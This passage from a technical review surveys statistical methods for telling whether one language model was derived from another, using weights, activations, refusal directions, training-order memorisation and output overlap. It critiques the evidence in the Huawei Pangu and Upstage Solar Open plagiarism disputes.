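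The argument is exact only for optimisers that treat all directions alike. AdamW scales the step for each weight separately, so it may cause some drift. Zhang and Goldstein rely on experiments to show that the drift is small.

Their method finds the rotation that best maps one model's embeddings onto the other's. If the models share an origin, that rotation should be close to no rotation at all, apart from a possible reordering of the dimensions. They bound the p-value with

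$$p \le n!\; e^{-c^2/2}$$

where n is the number of dimensions and c measures how close the best rotation is to a simple reordering, with a maximum of n. The factor n! allows for the number of possible orders. The formula leaves out a constant that makes little difference at this scale.

The researchers tested it on Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced the model's tokenizer and embeddings, set all the new embeddings to zero, and continued pretraining for 12 billion tokens. Because the model has 896 dimensions, the bound falls below 1 only when c exceeds about 102. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was 94.5, so the test found no evidence of a shared origin. After 3.3 billion tokens, c was 179.6, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. The new embeddings inherited no values from the old ones, but training gradually brought them into the same orientation because they had to work with the rest of the network.

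Such extreme p-values rule out independent starting weights, but they don't show that anyone copied a trained model. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models using two datasets and two random seeds, which determine the starting weights. The method linked models with the same seed even when their data differed, but not models with the same data and different seeds. Two developers who used the same software, seed and architecture could therefore have related models without exchanging weights. This is unlikely for large models from separate companies, but an investigator could check for it by comparing the models with a freshly initialised one.

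### Fingerprints in a model's preferences

The random starting weights also affect what a model predicts. Before any training, it assigns slightly higher probabilities to some tokens than to others, and the pattern depends on the seed. *SeedPrints* (Tong et al., 2026) found that traces of this pattern remain detectable throughout training, including later adaptation to a new domain.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes how to estimate the original preferences when an investigator has only the trained models. The investigator averages each model's outputs over many inputs, finds the output dimensions with the highest averages, and tests statistically whether the two models' preferences are related. Tong and colleagues argue that most other fingerprints depend on learned features and are therefore unreliable early in pretraining. That criticism applies less clearly to the test by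 Zhu and colleagues, which is also based on the starting weights.

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, compare models by the direction in their activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They run about 5,000 requests of each kind through each model and take the difference between the two average activations in each layer. They then average these differences across all but the first and last layers and compare the resulting vectors by cosine similarity. The method matched all 76 derivatives of six model families to the right family.

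| Kind of derivative | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Quantised | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| With a LoRA adapter | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Merged | 0.67 to 0.79 |

The refusal vectors of independently trained models had similarities close to zero. Xu and Sheng present this as a difference in behaviour, but the arbitrary numbering of dimensions probably explains much of it. Two models could separate harmful from harmless requests in much the same way and still have unrelated vectors, because dimension 5 in one does not correspond to dimension 5 in the other. If this explanation is right, the refusal vector reveals a shared origin for the same reason the other tests do, although it uses far less of the model.

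The derivatives in this study were mostly light modifications of chat models, so the results don't show whether the fingerprint survives long continued pretraining. A new developer who repeats the safety training on different data might also change the vector. If a model clearly belongs to a family but its refusal vector has moved a long way, someone may have weakened its safety training. The other methods can't provide this information.

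### Changes that weaken the tests

Pruning is the hardest of the six kinds of change for AWM, at least in the most extreme cases. Llama 3.2 3B scored 106 standard deviations above unrelated models, but Llama 3.2 1B scored only 12, the lowest of all 60 related pairs. For a model cut down this much, the layer-by-layer test by Zhu and colleagues seems a better choice, because it matched most of the layers individually.

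The refusal vector is more fragile. A pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B had a similarity of only about 0.3 to other models in its family, and two models with their safety training removed scored about 0.5. Xu and Sheng also report similarities of 0.53 to 0.63 for DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) point out in *TokenPrint* that DeepSeek built its distilled models on published base models, so this one inherited Llama's weights. Its low similarity therefore shows how far training can move the refusal vector in a true descendant. Xu and Sheng's explanation, that distillation doesn't preserve the original weights, is wrong for this model.

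| Test | Changes it tolerates | Changes that weaken it or rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, first test | Fine-tuning, long continued pretraining | Different network width, reordered units |
| Zhu and colleagues, second test | Pruning, reordered units, some changes of architecture | No proof that its scores are exact p-values |
| AWM | Fine-tuning, long continued pretraining, upcycling | Severe pruning |
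| Zhang and Goldstein | Long continued pretraining, pruning, upcycling | New embeddings that have had little training |
| SeedPrints | Long pretraining, later adaptation | A different tokenizer |
| Refusal vector | Quantisation, adapters, light fine-tuning | Pruning, heavy further training, removal of safety training |

Before concluding from a negative result that a model is independent, an investigator should therefore consider how the suspected developer might have altered it. Running two tests that use different parts of the network is more informative than repeating one. For example, if a model inherited its attention matrices but has new feed-forward networks, AWM could detect the connection even though a test on up-projections found nothing.

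### Which model came first

None of these similarity scores shows which model is the parent. Cosine similarity and CKA give the same score whether A is compared with B or B with A. A high score could mean that A descends from B, that B descends from A, or that both descend from a third model. Zhu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their tests, and so do Zhang and Goldstein. For instance, Zhang and Goldstein's method shows that Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B are related, but Alibaba's technical report leaves it unclear whether the company made the newer model by continuing to train the older one.

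Adding a third model helps only partly. If training from C to A moves the weights a distance of 3, and training from A to B moves them 4 in an unrelated direction, the distance from C to B is about 5, because unrelated directions are almost at right angles in a space with billions of dimensions. An investigator who knows only these three distances can tell that A lies between the other two, but not which model came first. The same distances could arise if B had come first and C last, or if B and C had both been trained from A.

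Choosing the most similar candidate as the parent is also unreliable, especially when similarity is measured from outputs. Wu and colleagues compared models' most probable tokens on 250 factual prompts. For each of five DeepSeek distilled models, they ranked 33 candidates by similarity. The true base model was always in the top two but came first only once. In two cases, the chat model made from the same base ranked above the base. Three models trained separately on identical data were more similar to each other on average (0.48) than distilled models were to their true bases (0.39).

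The pattern of shared parts can sometimes indicate which of two models came from the other. Zhang and Goldstein compared Upstage's early model SOLAR-10.7B, which has 48 layers, with Mistral 7B, which has 32. SOLAR's layers match the first 24 layers of Mistral followed by the last 24, so 16 of Mistral's layers appear twice in SOLAR. A developer could easily produce this pattern by stacking layers copied from Mistral. Deriving Mistral from SOLAR would require SOLAR to have two nearly identical sets of layers already. Upstage's own report confirms that SOLAR started from Mistral.

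Ordinary fine-tuning and continued pretraining leave no such duplicates. Some methods, including Model Tree Heritage Recovery, which Wu and colleagues cite, reconstruct whole family trees from weights. To find the root, they rely on some property changing in a predictable direction during training, which may not hold under an unusual training recipe.

Evidence from outside the final weights is usually more convincing. Publication dates can rule out some histories, since outsiders can't build on a company's weights before they are released or leaked, but they can't rule out an unpublished common ancestor. Saved checkpoints are better evidence. If a developer can show a series of checkpoints from random weights to the finished model, and the earliest ones are already related to the disputed model, the disputed model probably came from that series or from the same starting weights.

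## When similar weights do not prove copying: Pangu and Solar Open

If two models agree on arbitrary details such as the numbering of their hidden units, that is good evidence of a shared origin. But models can also resemble each other because their developers used similar architectures, training methods and text. A similarity score is evidence of copying only if independent models rarely score as high. Statisticians express the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio:

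$$\text{likelihood ratio}=\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{shared origin})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{independent training})}$$

If 95% of derived models reach a certain similarity score but only 1% of independent models do, derived models are 95 times as likely to reach it, and the score is strong evidence of copying. If 90% of independent models also reach it, that ratio falls to about 1.06 and the score is almost no evidence. In the disputes over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Upstage's Solar Open 100B, the accusers reported high scores but had not established how often independent models score as high.

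### The case against Pangu

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights. Within a week, a group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had upcycled it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model, instead of training it from scratch. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, set out the group's method, which is very simple:

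1. For each layer, take the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention block and calculate the standard deviation of all the numbers in each matrix.
2. For each kind of matrix, plot these values by layer to get a curve.
3. Subtract the curve's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which leaves only its shape.
4. If the two models have different numbers of layers, stretch the shorter curve by interpolation.
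5. Calculate the correlation between the two models' curves.

For one kind of matrix M and two models A and B with L layers each, the score is

$$r^{M}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\hat\sigma^{M}_{A,l}\,\hat\sigma^{M}_{B,l}$$

where σ̂ is the normalised standard deviation in layer l. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

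HonestAGI had some supporting evidence. The two models' feed-forward networks also had similar curves. When Alibaba upcycled one of its own small dense models into Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, the new model kept much the same attention curves as its parent, so the method can detect the kind of copying it alleged.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on 5 July. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the lab said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips and had not continued training another company's model. It acknowledged using some code from other open-source models and said it had followed the licences and marked the copyright in the source files, as Zhang Yushuo reported for Yicai in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (2025). Reused code, like a shared architecture, is weak evidence of where the weights came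 from. Early training checkpoints would have been much better evidence, but neither news report mentions them.

### How much the 0.927 was worth

HonestAGI's result was a good reason to investigate Pangu, but it was too weak to establish copying. The standard deviation of a matrix doesn't depend on the order of its rows and columns, so the method is hard to defeat by rearranging a model. But using only standard deviations also discards the arbitrary details that independent models are very unlikely to share. The method compares only how the spread of the weights changes with depth, which could be similar in two models whose developers chose similar starting values and learning rates.

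The method also reduces billions of weights to very few numbers. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so each curve has 48 points, and neighbouring points are often close together. A trend common to many models can then produce a high correlation without any copying. If that trend accounted for 90% of the variation in each curve, and the rest was independent, the correlation would be about 0.9.

Yoon and colleagues say they also calculated p-values for the correlations. The usual calculation assumes that the points are independent and that unrelated models have a correlation of zero, but their own comparison shows that typical pairs have correlations well above zero. With 48 points, a correlation of 0.5 gives a t-statistic of about 3.9 and a p-value of about 0.0003, even though 0.5 is in the middle of the range for most pairs.

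Pangu's score needs to be compared with those of other pairs of models, and Yoon and colleagues had few of them. Their twelve models make only 66 pairs, and each model appears in 11 of those. Scores within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so the highest came close to Pangu's. They attribute this range to natural variation among models from one company. If that is right, similar training methods can produce scores almost as high as the one they treat as proof of copying. For the feed-forward networks, they estimated normal variation from just one other pair. Most of their remaining checks used models known to share an origin, which can show that the method detects real relationships but not how often it reports false ones.

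The way HonestAGI published its accusation made it harder to check. The paper lists six names but no institution other than HonestAGI, and The Decoder calls the GitHub analysis anonymous and reports that it was later deleted. The paper also gives Pangu's training as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another. Anonymous authors can still calculate correctly, but getting them to answer questions or correct mistakes is difficult. Yoon and colleagues also went well beyond their evidence when they accused Huawei of fabricating its technical report.

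HonestAGI's method has done poorly in later tests. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that its score reached high values even for independently developed models, while AWM and HuRef, which compare the weights more directly, stayed near zero. This contradicts the low baseline in the original paper and suggests that the baseline depends heavily on which models are compared. Zhang and Goldstein compared their method with four others, including HonestAGI's, on a public benchmark called LeaFBench, and only theirs scored perfectly on both measures of accuracy.

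Zhang and Goldstein also included Pangu in a separate comparison of 25 models. They describe its origin as unclear and draw no conclusion about the model in their text. The weaknesses of HonestAGI's method don't clear Huawei, since an unreliable test can still be right, but the published correlation doesn't justify saying that Huawei copied Qwen.

### Solar Open and the LayerNorm vectors

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the South Korean start-up Sionic AI, accused Upstage of deriving Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. Upstage had entered Solar Open in a government-funded project to develop Korean models. According to Asia Business Daily, Ko called it regrettable that someone had submitted a suspected fine-tuned copy of a Chinese model to a project paid for by taxpayers.

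KoreaTechDesk reports that Ko's analysis found a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between the two models' LayerNorm parameters, the numbers by which a layer scales each dimension of its input. Developers normally set all of these parameters to 1 before training, and most remain positive afterwards. Two independently developed models of the same width would therefore have a LayerNorm similarity of exactly 1 before training.

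Ko's critics replied that mostly positive vectors score high in any pair. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors, and lists of numbers that are all close to 1 point in nearly the same direction. Consider these three short vectors:

- A = (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1)
- B = (0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1)
- C = (0.91, 1.08, 0.90, 1.11)

B has the same average as A but an unrelated pattern of high and low values. C is a slightly altered copy of A. The dot product of A and B is 4.00, and each has a squared length of 4.04, so their cosine similarity is 4.00/4.04, or 0.990. Subtracting the mean of 1 turns A into (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and B into (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which makes their dot product, and therefore their cosine similarity, zero.

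| Pair | Cosine similarity | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, unrelated patterns | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| A and C, altered copy | 1.000 | 0.993 |

More generally, if two long vectors have the same mean m and standard deviation s, but their patterns are unrelated, their cosine similarity is about

$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{1+(s/m)^2}$$

If the numbers typically vary by 10% around their mean, the score is 0.99. If they vary by 50%, it is still 0.8. A score of 0.99 may therefore mean only that the scaling factors in both models are fairly uniform.

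Subtracting the mean would have corrected this mistake, but it doesn't always work. HonestAGI's method already subtracts the mean of each curve, and a trend shared by many models can still produce a high correlation. An investigator has to consider what else the models could have in common and then measure how similar independent models are.

LayerNorm parameters also make up only about 0.0004% of Solar Open's 102 billion weights. Each of its 48 layers has two LayerNorm vectors of 4,096 numbers, for a total of about 393,000 weights. If Solar Open were a fine-tuned copy of GLM, its attention matrices should also closely match GLM's, so a test that compares those matrices, such as AWM, would have been far more informative.

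### How the Solar Open dispute ended

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, denied the accusation and presented the company's case at a verification meeting in Seoul on 2 January. He also rejected a claim that Upstage had taken another model's source code and manipulated its licence. Digital Today reports that he said the company had used parts of Hugging Face's open-source code in the software for running Solar Open, which the Apache 2.0 licence allows, and had since corrected the attribution.

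*South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the dispute ended within days with a public apology and technical verification. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that South Korea's science minister thanked both Kim and Ko for the debate. The science ministry still planned another check of Upstage's submission before the project's evaluation in mid-January. That was sensible, because showing that Ko's evidence was weak did not establish where Solar Open's weights came from.

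### Unrelated models with similar activations

Researchers have made similar mistakes with more elaborate methods. REEF, a widely cited test of model origin, runs the same 200 questions through two models and records the activations at the last token of each question in layer 18. It then uses CKA, the similarity measure that AWM applies to weights, to test whether questions that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. A score below 0.5 counts as a sign that the models are unrelated.

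*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested CKA on pairs of unrelated random datasets. The average score should have been close to zero, but with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers each, it was 0.976.

The cause is a bias that appears when there are far more dimensions than samples. CKA first makes a table for each model of how similar every sample is to every other. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random samples are almost at right angles, so the entries off the diagonal are small. The diagonal, where each sample meets itself, is large in both tables. CKA then finds that the two tables look alike, although all they share is that every sample resembles itself. For random data with n samples and d dimensions, the score is approximately

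$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{d}{d+n}$$

With d = 8,192 and n = 200, this gives 0.976, the value that Tang, Wu and colleagues measured. A corrected version of CKA, which leaves out the diagonal and adjusts for sample size, scored 0.001 on the same random data.

The correction did not solve the problem for real language models. Tang, Wu and colleagues compared seven base models from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen series, none of which, by their account, derives from another. The corrected scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69, so every pair would have exceeded REEF's threshold. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which come from different companies, scored 0.774.

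To find out why, the researchers replaced all the weights in the seven models with random values and repeated the comparison. The average similarity fell to 0.46. The architecture and the shared questions therefore account for part of the similarity, and training adds the rest. Models that learn to predict similar text apparently come to group questions in similar ways, even when one is not a copy of another.

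They then tested REEF itself on the base and chat versions of all seven models. With the corrected CKA, pairs from the same model averaged 0.801 and other pairs 0.646, but the two ranges overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B was more similar to Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own chat version (0.674). Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but could not separate these pairs. Zhang and Goldstein also compared individual layers and found REEF similarities above 0.9 between some layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, which have no known connection.

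### Comparing how activations change between layers

Tang, Wu and colleagues propose TrFP, a method that compares how much each layer changes the activations instead of the activations themselves. They reason that two models may arrive at similar representations through different sequences of changes, while a derived model tends to keep its parent's sequence.

For each of 200 prompts, TrFP records the activations h at the last token before the first layer and after every layer. It then calculates three numbers for each layer l:

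$$\rho_l=\frac{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l\rVert},\qquad \delta_l=\rho_l-\rho_{l-1},\qquad e_l=\lVert h_{l+1}-h_0\rVert$$

For each layer, ρ is the size of the layer's change relative to its input, δ is the difference between this ρ and the previous layer's, and e is the distance from the starting activations to the layer's output. Suppose a model has only two dimensions and a layer changes the activations from (3, 4) to (3, 7). The change has length 3 and the input has length 5, so ρ is 0.6. If ρ was 0.5 in the previous layer, δ is 0.1. If the activations began at (0, 3), e is 5.

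The method next subtracts the average over all prompts at each layer and divides by a typical size for the whole model. This removes any trend with depth, such as later layers making larger changes regardless of the prompt. The resulting values show which prompts a given layer changes more or less than usual. The method compares these patterns by cosine similarity, prompt by prompt, at matching relative depths in the two models, and averages the results. Because it uses only lengths, reordering a model's dimensions doesn't affect the score.

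The researchers tested TrFP and five older methods on 56 models from the same seven series, including fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled versions. They compared each model with the base and chat versions of every series, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. Of the older methods, PCS and ICS, both from the work on HuRef, compare weights, while REEF, CREF and AttnDiff compare activations or attention patterns. PCS could not handle the quantised models, so its results cover fewer pairs.

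| Method | Related pairs identified | Unrelated pairs cleared | Average score, related pairs | Average score, unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrFP | 100% | 100% | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| ICS | 93.9% | 100% | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| PCS | 91.7% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| AttnDiff | 100% | 28.6% | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| CREF | 100% | 2.1% | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| REEF | 100% | 0% | 0.89 | 0.73 |

All the methods used a threshold of 0.5, which disadvantages those that score every pair highly. AttnDiff, for example, might do much better with a higher threshold. But a high average score for related pairs isn't enough to show that a method can distinguish them from unrelated ones. AttnDiff has the highest such average in the table, and at this threshold it would wrongly classify most unrelated models as related.

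TrFP also did well on heavily altered descendants of Llama 2 7B. Its scores stayed close to 1 for Code Llama and Llemma, despite their long continued pretraining, and remained stable for pruned versions. PCS showed almost no similarity after pruning.

The evidence for TrFP is still limited. The 672 unrelated pairs come from only seven series, which can be paired in 21 ways, so they are much weaker evidence about false positives than 672 independent comparisons would be. TrFP also scores unrelated models much higher on average than PCS and ICS do. A harder test would use independently trained models that share the same data and training method, like the pair that Zhu and colleagues trained to check their own tests. TrFP also gives no p-value and requires access to both models' activations.

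### What an accuser should be able to show

Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA for disputes like the one over Pangu. They regard a false accusation as worse than a missed copy, so the tool reports a match only when its estimated probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports that the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive. It combines HonestAGI's curves with three other measurements of the weights and shows each score beside the range of scores for unrelated models.

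That range should come from models as similar as possible to the accused pair. For Pangu, these would be independent models with about the same number of layers and similar training methods. Comparison with a much smaller model, or one with a very different design, could make an ordinary resemblance look remarkable. The accuser should also publish the whole range, since an average can hide a few unrelated pairs with very high scores.

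An error rate has to take account of how many models the investigator searched. In a test with 107 unrelated pairs, modelDNA made no false accusations at its 0.90 threshold. That result is still compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. If the rate were 3% and the errors were independent, a search through the tool's 37 reference models would produce at least one false match about two thirds of the time:

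$$1-0.97^{37}\approx 0.68$$

At a rate of 0.01%, the chance would be about 0.4%. The first test by Zhu and colleagues can support a rate this low because its p-values are exact. Methods that rely on a sample of unrelated pairs would need thousands of pairs.

Some evidence is convincing without a large sample because an independently trained model would have almost no way to produce it. In 2024, investigators showed that much of the Llama3-V project was copied from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. One clue, which Zhang and Goldstein describe, was that Llama3-V could match rare ancient Chinese inscriptions with modern characters, an ability that came from the MiniCPM developers' own training data.

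Other people also need to be able to repeat the analysis. Deleting the original Pangu analysis made this harder, but both models' weights were public and the paper gives the formulas, so Bin Adil and Aamir go too far in saying that no neutral party could rerun the numbers. An accuser should publish the code and the exact versions of the models, and ask someone with no stake in the result to run the code before naming a company. This need not take long, since modelDNA takes about two minutes per model on an ordinary computer and Zhang and Goldstein's test takes less than an hour.

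## Testing a model that can only be queried

The tests on weights require a copy of both models. When a company offers a model only through an application or an API (an interface through which other software sends it text), outsiders can examine only its answers. Occasionally other evidence reveals the base model, as a model identifier did for Cursor's Composer 2. Otherwise, an investigator has to infer the model's origin from its behaviour. This is harder because similar behaviour can come from shared weights, from training on the same text, or from training one model on the other's answers.

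### Traces of the training order

Language models memorize text from late in their training better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether one model descends from another. A palimpsest is a parchment that still shows traces of erased writing. Similarly, if someone trains a published model further, the new model should still give slightly higher probabilities to passages from late in the original model's training.

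The test has five steps:

1. The investigator takes a random sample of passages from the original model's training data and notes when the model saw each one.
2. They obtain the logarithm of the probability that the suspect model gives to each passage.
3. They subtract the same figure for an unrelated reference model, because some passages are easier to predict than others.
4. They calculate the rank correlation between these differences and the training order.
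5. They convert the correlation to a p-value.

The statistic is

$$\phi=\rho\Big(\big\{\log\mu(x_i)-\log\mu_0(x_i)\big\}_{i=1}^{n},\ \{t_i\}_{i=1}^{n}\Big)$$

where xᵢ is a passage, tᵢ is its place in the training order, μ is the suspect model's probability, μ₀ is the reference model's and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation.

The p-value is exact for the same reason as in the first test by Zhu and colleagues, with passages in place of hidden units. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so every order of the passages is equally likely, and a model unconnected to the training run can't depend on which order was used. The p-value stays valid even if the suspect model trained on the same passages in a different order.

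The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With 1,000 passages, a correlation of 0.01 gives a t-statistic of about 0.3, which is no evidence. With a million passages, the same correlation gives a t-statistic of 10, and the chance of an independent model producing one that high is less than 1 in 10²³.

### Results on Pythia and OLMo

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 derivatives of models from the Pythia and OLMo series, whose training data and data order are public. The derivatives had 1 billion to 12 billion weights, and most came from supervised fine-tuning or preference training. The team used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for Pythia and at least a million for OLMo. The team reports that all but six derivatives had p-values of at most 10⁻⁸, but its detailed results show seven above that level. The table gives examples.

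| Suspect model | Relation to the tested training run | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B with preference training | Derivative | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ |
| Pythia 6.9B fine-tuned on clinical text | Derivative | 3 × 10⁻⁹⁶ |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | Derivative | 1 × 10⁻²³ |
| fin-pythia-1.4b | Derivative | 0.64 |
| Pythia 6.9B trained with another random seed | Independent | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | Independent | 0.13 |

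Four of the exceptions were Pythia models with 1.4 billion weights. In three of these, including fin-pythia, fine-tuning had raised the loss on pretraining text from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. These models escaped detection, but they had also lost much of what the original could do. The remaining exceptions were OLMo models with p-values still below 10⁻⁴.

The test also exposed a labelling error. According to its documentation, one 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model was trained on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents, but its probabilities matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

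The evidence for continued pretraining comes from later checkpoints of the developers' own runs, which the team treated as derivatives. After Pythia 6.9B had trained for 70,000 steps and then another 70,000, the test for the order of the training data in the first half gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶. The signal was weaker in smaller models. OLMo 7B still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ after another 544 billion tokens. A later version gave one below 10⁻⁴ after another 2.3 trillion, but this required 256 million tokens of queries.

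These runs are far longer than the Estonian team's, which used 48 billion tokens, but the additional text came mostly from the same collections as before. Text in a new language or field might erase the traces faster, or it might erase them more slowly because the model would not see the old passages again in a different order. Testing published models that outsiders have adapted with tens of billions of new tokens would help settle this.

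### What the test requires and what it can prove

The test's main limitation is that it requires the training data and its order, which most developers keep secret, so usually only the developer can run it on suspected descendants. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of a small part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so others could check the result.

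The test also works much better with a closely matched reference model. In one comparison, the team used 20 million tokens to test a Pythia 6.9B model on its own training order. The p-value was about 10⁻¹⁹ when the reference was a separately trained model of the same size and nearly the same data. It was 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference and 0.21 with no reference. Few commercial models have such a close match, so testing them may take many more queries.

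If the API returns only text, the investigator can estimate the token probabilities the test needs. They give the model the first 16 tokens of a training passage and check whether it continues with the real next token. The share of attempts that succeed estimates that token's probability. Even one attempt per passage can be enough, since errors tend to average out over millions of passages. On 3 million passages from OLMo 7B's training data, the test gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ with one attempt per passage and 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ with four. Sixteen attempts did no better than four. These tests used the unmodified model, and a derivative would probably need more passages.

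Cost is less of a problem. The team estimates that obtaining probabilities for 8 million eight-token passages would have cost about $179 at GPT-4.1 mini's May 2025 prices.

A very low p-value rules out chance, but it doesn't prove that the suspect model inherited weights. Pythia models of different sizes started from separate weights but were trained on the same text in the same order, and the test links all of them to that order. A developer who reused a published training order would produce the same match. Distillation might also pass on some of the correlation from the teacher model to the student. Both explanations are easier to investigate than a general resemblance because they require a specific connection to the original training run.

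### When only the text is available

Sometimes an investigator can't query the model and has only text it may have generated, such as a social media account's posts. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose two tests for this situation.

The first looks for sequences of up to eight tokens that appear in both the suspect text and the original training data. Text from a descendant should share more sequences with the later training batches. The team indexed part of the data from the first 100,000 training steps of Pythia 6.9B, then tested text from that checkpoint and later ones. The table shows median p-values.

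| Additional training steps | 1.28 million tokens of text | 19.2 million tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 0.26 | 0.044 |
| 20,000 | 0.30 | 0.087 |
| 30,000 | 0.51 | 0.044 |
| 43,000 | 0.56 | 0.29 |

With 19 million tokens of text, the test gave only borderline evidence after 10,000 additional training steps and none after 43,000, so the team's conclusion that it can withstand a substantial amount of further training is generous. The test might help developers estimate how much of a website's text their model produced, but it can't support an accusation about a few posts.

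The second test needs far less text but more computation. The developer repeats the last part of pretraining several times from a saved checkpoint, with the data in a new order each time. Text from the original model should be slightly more probable under the original than under these copies. With tiny models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. With three existing versions of OLMo 2 7B that differed only in the order of their last 50 billion training tokens, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but results varied widely between trials. These p-values are approximate, unlike those of the first test.

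The second test fails after a little further training. In the tiny models, it stopped working once the suspect model had trained on additional documents equal to 1% of the original pretraining, even when the investigator had 32,000 tokens of text. Many continued pretraining runs would train on more than that.

### Shared data can look like shared weights

A simpler approach is to ask two models the same questions and measure how similar their answers are. It requires no training data, but the results are harder to interpret. TokenPrint, the method that Wu and colleagues used to look for the bases of DeepSeek's distilled models, compares each model's 20 most probable next tokens after prompts such as "The capital of France is". The similarity of models a and b is the average overlap between their lists:

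$$S(a,b)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\frac{|F_a(p)\cap F_b(p)|}{|F_a(p)\cup F_b(p)|}$$

P is the set of prompts, and F(p) is a model's list for prompt p. If two lists of 20 tokens share 13, they contain 27 distinct tokens, and the overlap is 13/27, or 0.48. Some overlap occurs whatever the prompt, because certain tokens are common everywhere. The corrected score therefore subtracts the overlap between the two models' lists for different prompts.

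| Relationship | Pairs | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical training data, separate weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Distilled model and the base it was built on | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The models in the first row are Pythia models of different sizes, which inherited nothing from one another. Their scores show that shared data can make models as similar as shared weights can. Their lead over the distilled models rests on three pairs in each row and almost disappears after the correction, so it doesn't establish that shared data generally makes models more alike than shared weights do. A raw score of about 0.4 would be almost no evidence of descent if the two developers might have used the same data. GPT-2 and OPT, which different companies trained separately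 on overlapping web text, scored 0.40.

The effect also appears in models that other organisations trained on the Pile, some with different tokenizers and one, RWKV, with a different basic architecture. When Wu and colleagues compared the final outputs of these models with Pythia's, the corrected scores were between 0.35 and 0.43, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models. Shared knowledge can't explain the similarity found very early in training. After 0.7% of training, two Pythia models already had a corrected score of 0.25, although the correct answer was among the top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts.

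A test by Nikolic and colleagues has the same weakness. It counts how often two models predict the same next token and compares the result with the rates for unrelated models. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied it to Pythia 1.4B and found a similarity of 0.798 to a model trained separately on nearly the same data, higher than the 0.771 for one of Pythia's own fine-tuned versions. The test would have given the separate model a p-value of about 10⁻⁵, wrongly suggesting with high confidence that it was derived from Pythia 1.4B.

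Very high similarity is still informative. Qwen2.5 32B and its chat version scored 0.81 on TokenPrint, far above the 0.51 of the most similar Pythia pair. The three distilled models scored lower against their bases, probably because DeepSeek's training changed their answers more. DeepSeek trained them on another model's answers, so their scores are weak evidence about continued pretraining on raw text, which might reduce similarity by a different amount.

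Wu and colleagues tested how closely distillation makes a model resemble its teacher. They queried DeepSeek-V3 through its API and compared its most frequent first token on each prompt with those of smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with it on 69% of prompts, and DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama agreed on 79%. But two Qwen3 models agreed on 86%, more than any of the distilled models, so high agreement didn't identify which models were distilled.

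Wu and colleagues also prove that if two training histories lead to the same measurements, no score calculated from those measurements can tell the histories apart. Their conclusion that behavioural evidence can establish only that models learned from similar data is too broad. The training-order test also uses only a model's outputs, but it compares them with a randomly shuffled data order that an independent model could not have matched by chance. TokenPrint does not use the order. Pythia models of different sizes scored 0.463 when they had seen their data in the same order and 0.462 when they had not.

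### Comparing mistakes

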